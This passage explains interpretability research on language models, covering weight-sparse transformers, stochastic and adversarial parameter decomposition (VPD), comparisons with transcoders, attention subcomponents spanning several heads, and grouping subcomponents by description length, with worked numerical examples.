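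They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a switch for every node, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights, and looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. They replaced the value of each removed node with its average. At the same performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

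The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal selects the matching mark.

The researchers tested a prediction based on the circuit for closing lists. To detect whether a list is nested inside another, the model marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. A longer list contains more tokens per bracket, which lowers the average, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram,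 although the researchers had chosen to interpret circuits that seemed simple.

Sparse training has much greater drawbacks than the penalties in small networks. For a given model size, more sparsity makes predictions worse. Making the model larger improves both ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the best dense models. Interpreting one circuit also took a researcher about a day.

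To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. Changes in the sparse model could then help explain the dense one, but the results are preliminary.

Small circuits are also not the same as modules. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The others presumably serve different behaviours, so the circuit is easy to isolate for one task but is not a separate part of the network.

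Sparse training may reduce the need for groups. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable. The models tested included a sparse model from Gao and colleagues. The same was not true of Pythia-70m, a dense model tested for comparison. Explaining a dense model's parameters piece by piece would first require another way to divide them.

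## Decomposing a language model's weights into components

Parameter decomposition divides a dense model by writing its weights as a sum of parts. A part can be any set of weights with the same layout as the whole network, and most of those weights may be zero. It doesn't have to correspond to a neuron, an attention head or a layer.

The parts should sum to the original weights, so that together they are the network itself rather than an imitation of it. The network should need only a few of them on any one input. Each part should also be simple, because otherwise the whole network would count as a single part, which would explain nothing.

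### One matrix, two ways to split it

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). With a semicolon between rows, one way to split W is

W = [3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

The part [2, 2; 2, 2] turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), as W does, and turns (1, −1) into zero. The other part turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), as W does, and turns (1, 1) into zero. So for each of these inputs, one part alone gives the same output as W.

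Both parts are rank-one matrices, meaning each is a column of numbers u times a row of numbers vᵀ. Each part reads the direction v from its input and writes the direction u to its output.

Splitting W by rows, into [3, 1; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 1, 3], also gives two rank-one parts that add up to W. This split divides W by neuron, since each row computes one neuron's input. But both rows are needed on both kinds of input, so it meets the second aim less well.

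A real matrix can have more rank-one parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

### From attributions to random ablation

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered on an input, then kept the k most important parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists its drawbacks: every part took as much memory as the whole network, the analyst had to guess k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what a part does.

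Their stochastic version instead splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts, called subcomponents, and uses ablation to decide which ones an input needs. A small trained network gives each subcomponent c an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m:

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

Each r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so training may remove all, part or none of the subcomponent. In the two-by-two example, the input (1, 1) gives the output (4m₁, 4m₁) whatever m₂ is. The first subcomponent therefore needs an importance of 1, and the second can have 0.

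Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances together. It penalises any change in the model's output under these random masks, any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, and the size of the importances. Without the last penalty, every importance could be 1. Bushnaq and colleagues used this method to recover the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some that the attribution-based version could barely decompose.

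Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic version to transformers. Their toy model, which had two attention layers, was required to find an earlier copy of the last token and output the token that followed it. The decomposition recovered the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

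They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing two subcomponents in the first MLP layer made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing another did the same for "golf", with little effect on unrelated facts. Two sentences use very little of the model, and Christensen and Smith warn that training can add new computations to the unused parts. They changed the loss to discourage this.

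### Ablations chosen to do damage

Random masks can miss serious faults. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and each changes the score of the next word by 0.1, half raising it and half lowering it. Their effects cancel when all of them are on and nearly cancel under random masks, where the typical error is about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that lower the score raises it by 5. Random masks almost never remove that particular set, so the subcomponents looked unimportant.

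Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore adds a second kind of mask. It uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted masks that change the model's output most, and training then reduces that change. This is a stricter test because every combination of unimportant subcomponents should be removable, including the one whose removal changes the output most. Without this step in training, the researchers could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

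The test can also be too strict. In a model with superposition, the 100 small effects might be harmless interference from circuits unrelated to the input. For evaluation, the researchers therefore require the search to use one set of choices for a whole batch of texts. The search can then exploit a systematic fault in the decomposition, but not the chance pattern of interference on one text.

VPD also adds a penalty for subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is needed on n tokens of a batch, the penalty grows as n log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent needed on 500 tokens has a penalty of 4,484, while two needed on 250 tokens each have a combined penalty of 3,986. The ordinary importance penalty would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor separating the jobs.

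### A four-layer model in ten thousand parts

The researchers trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of the subcomponents still in use, or 2.1%.

To measure what the decomposition leaves out, they compared the decomposed model's prediction loss with the original model's. They also found the point in the original model's training when it had reached the same loss.

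| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, others randomly masked | 2.84 | 27% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed subcomponents on, the model predicts as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training. Leaving the others partly on improves its predictions, so they still do something useful.

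Adversarial masks show this more clearly. After 20 steps of searching for the worst masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. It rose to 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160, when the predictions bore little resemblance to the original ones. The researchers say they want more robustness than this, but they don't know how much a good decomposition should have.

Going by its published dimensions, the network that assigns the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The rule for when each subcomponent matters is therefore complex, though the subcomponents themselves may be simple.

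### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with sparse latents. When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. However, the comparison favored VPD because its training rewards accurate final outputs, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations.

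The researchers also trained transcoders on the final outputs. Some received clean inputs from the original model, and others received inputs containing errors from earlier replaced layers. The table shows the increase in loss.

| | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
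| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested as they were trained. But the transcoders fail badly in the other condition, which suggests that they learned to compensate for particular errors instead of computing what the MLP computes. VPD's stability across the two conditions is a better argument for it than its advantage in one of them.

The researchers also measured how interpretable the units are by giving a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asking it to pick the odd one out. Subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final outputs.

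### Splitting and reproducibility

VPD should be less prone to feature splitting than an SAE because its masks may switch unimportant parts back on during training. Suppose training replaced [2, 2; 2, 2] with two identical copies, each marked as needed on half the inputs, plus a third part to cancel the excess. If a mask leaves the unneeded copy half on and the third part off, the input (1, 1) gives (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), and training penalizes the error. SAE training has no such penalty for adding narrower latents.

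The results support this. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use, by a slightly stricter count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

In a second, weaker comparison, 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents across the smallest and largest VPD runs. The VPD figure could also be low because many subcomponents had no close match at all.

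Runs that differ only in their random seed give some reason to suspect this. For each unit in one run, the researchers found the most similar unit in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs.

| Units compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on final outputs | 0.44 |
| Subcomponents, direction read | 0.52 |
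| Subcomponents, direction written | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, whole rank-one matrix | 0.28 |
| Subcomponents merged into groups | 0.32 |

The figure of 0.28 is lower partly because a whole matrix matches only if both of its directions do. It is far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but it doesn't suggest that different runs find the same parts. Merging subcomponents hardly improved the match. In contrast, when Gerasimov and colleagues studied unstable SAE latents, they found that the latents' shared subspace was much more reproducible than the latents themselves.

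### Attention that spans several heads

Each attention layer of the model has six heads. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Researchers usually treat the head as the unit of analysis, but VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all six heads together, so one subcomponent can span several heads.

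Within one head, the match between the current activation x and an earlier activation x′ is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

score = Σ (x · v_q)(u_q · u_k)(x′ · v_k)

Here u_q and u_k are the sections of the two written directions that belong to that head. (The model also rotates these sections according to the distance between the tokens, so a pair can contribute more when the tokens are close together.) Researchers can therefore study each pair's share of the attention separately.

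In the second layer, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. But most of the layer's other heads also attend to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed on nearly every token, interact strongly at short distances in several heads. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

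The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text. Some heads attend only a few tokens back, and one attends much further back. A single head therefore contributes to several behaviours, each of which involves several heads.

Removing one subcomponent changed the same behaviour across heads, which is good evidence against treating every head as a unit. But heads are still relevant. A third behaviour, attention from verbs such as "is" back to "it" or "there", is mostly in one head and partly in another. The heads that attend to recent tokens also seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, so they are not just copies of one another.

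### Predicting "her" and editing emoticons

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers drew an attribution graph of the subcomponents behind this prediction. Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" when everything else was switched off, and the probability rose to 0.895. One path in the graph carried forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other responded to the verb "lost".

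The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they can't suppress the other pathways that would produce something else. They are therefore not the complete small circuit they appear to be. With adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, and even those gave a probability of only 0.443 in the worst case.

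The researchers expect the same problem wherever people find circuits by learning which parts to keep, without adversarial tests. That would include the learned switches of Csordás and colleagues. The problem is also a reason for caution about the six neurons that determine the words after "an", since Shilov and colleagues tested them by setting other neurons to zero rather than searching for the most harmful combination.

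To test whether they understood a subcomponent well enough to change it, the researchers picked one that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The example shows that a label can be accurate enough to guide an edit, but not that such edits are usually the best choice.

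### Merging subcomponents by description length

A subcomponent belongs to one matrix and has rank one, but a mechanism may need several directions or several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues left the grouping implicit, since the right groups were obvious in their toy models. VPD has an explicit procedure, which looks for the groups that give the shortest description of what the network uses. It minimises

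cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

The sum runs over the k groups. A group counts as needed on a token if any of its subcomponents is needed there, and sᵢ is the number of tokens on which group i is needed. Naming the group takes log₂ k bits each time it is needed. rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in the group, and α sets how much describing each one adds to the sum.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so a name takes 10 bits. Two single subcomponents are each needed on 100 tokens, 90 of which they share. Kept separate, they add 200 × (10 + α) to the description length. Merged, they are needed on 110 tokens and add 110 × (10 + 2α), ignoring the tiny change in k. Merging saves 900 bits of names but adds 20α, because the description includes an unneeded subcomponent on 20 tokens. Merging therefore shortens the description if α is below 45. If the two shared only 50 tokens, α would have to be below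 5.

A high α merges only subcomponents that are nearly always needed together, and lowering it gives fewer, larger groups. At α = 0, the shortest description puts all subcomponents in one group, because identifying the only group takes no bits.

The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and calculates how much each possible merger would change the objective it minimizes. It picks a merger at random, strongly favoring the few that give the lowest objective, because always picking the lowest could lead to a poor final grouping. It repeats this until one group is left, then goes back to the stage where further mergers stopped lowering the objective.

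One resulting group responds to opening angle brackets and includes subcomponents from two attention layers. But the method only counts subcomponents that are needed on the same token. A query subcomponent on one token and the key subcomponent it matches on an earlier token may therefore never be grouped, even if neither is useful alone. The researchers also did not tune α carefully.

The researchers had a method for grouping subcomponents but rarely used it, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable without merging. This is evidence for small units. However, VPD favours small units by design, because it limits each subcomponent to rank one and penalises frequent use. A subcomponent can also have a clear label without explaining a behaviour, as the 150 subcomponents behind "her" show. Each subcomponent reads a single direction, so a feature such as the circle of weekdays would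 need at least two.

The attention results also make it harder to say what counts as a small unit. The subcomponent for recent tokens is small in that it has rank one, but it extends across several heads, so someone who started from heads would have to group pieces of them to find it.

### Whether these are the network's own parts

The model is tiny by current standards, and the researchers examined only a few of its behaviours. Larger models will probably need better searches for harmful masks and larger networks to assign the importances. Christensen and Smith's work on GPT-2 Small doesn't settle whether VPD scales, because it used the earlier method and only two sentences.

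The approach also assumes that a network has separable mechanisms and doesn't use all of them on every input. Each token needs 2.1% of the subcomponents, which fits that assumption, but training rewards low importances, so some sparsity was expected. The loss of accuracy and the damage from adversarial masks suggest that the separation is only approximate. Even a perfect list of parts wouldn't show how they combine, because the activation functions in the MLP layers can make one part's effect depend on another. Early measurements suggest that most of these interactions are limited, though the researchers call the measure crude.

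Different decompositions can add up to the same weights, as the two splits of the small matrix showed. The other aims narrow the choice, but the low similarity between decompositions from different seeds suggests that many score about equally well, and the researchers accept that this may be so. If it is, claims about what the network does could still be sound even though the parts are partly arbitrary. It would help to know whether decompositions from other seeds also trace attention to recent tokens to one pair of subcomponents that spans several heads.
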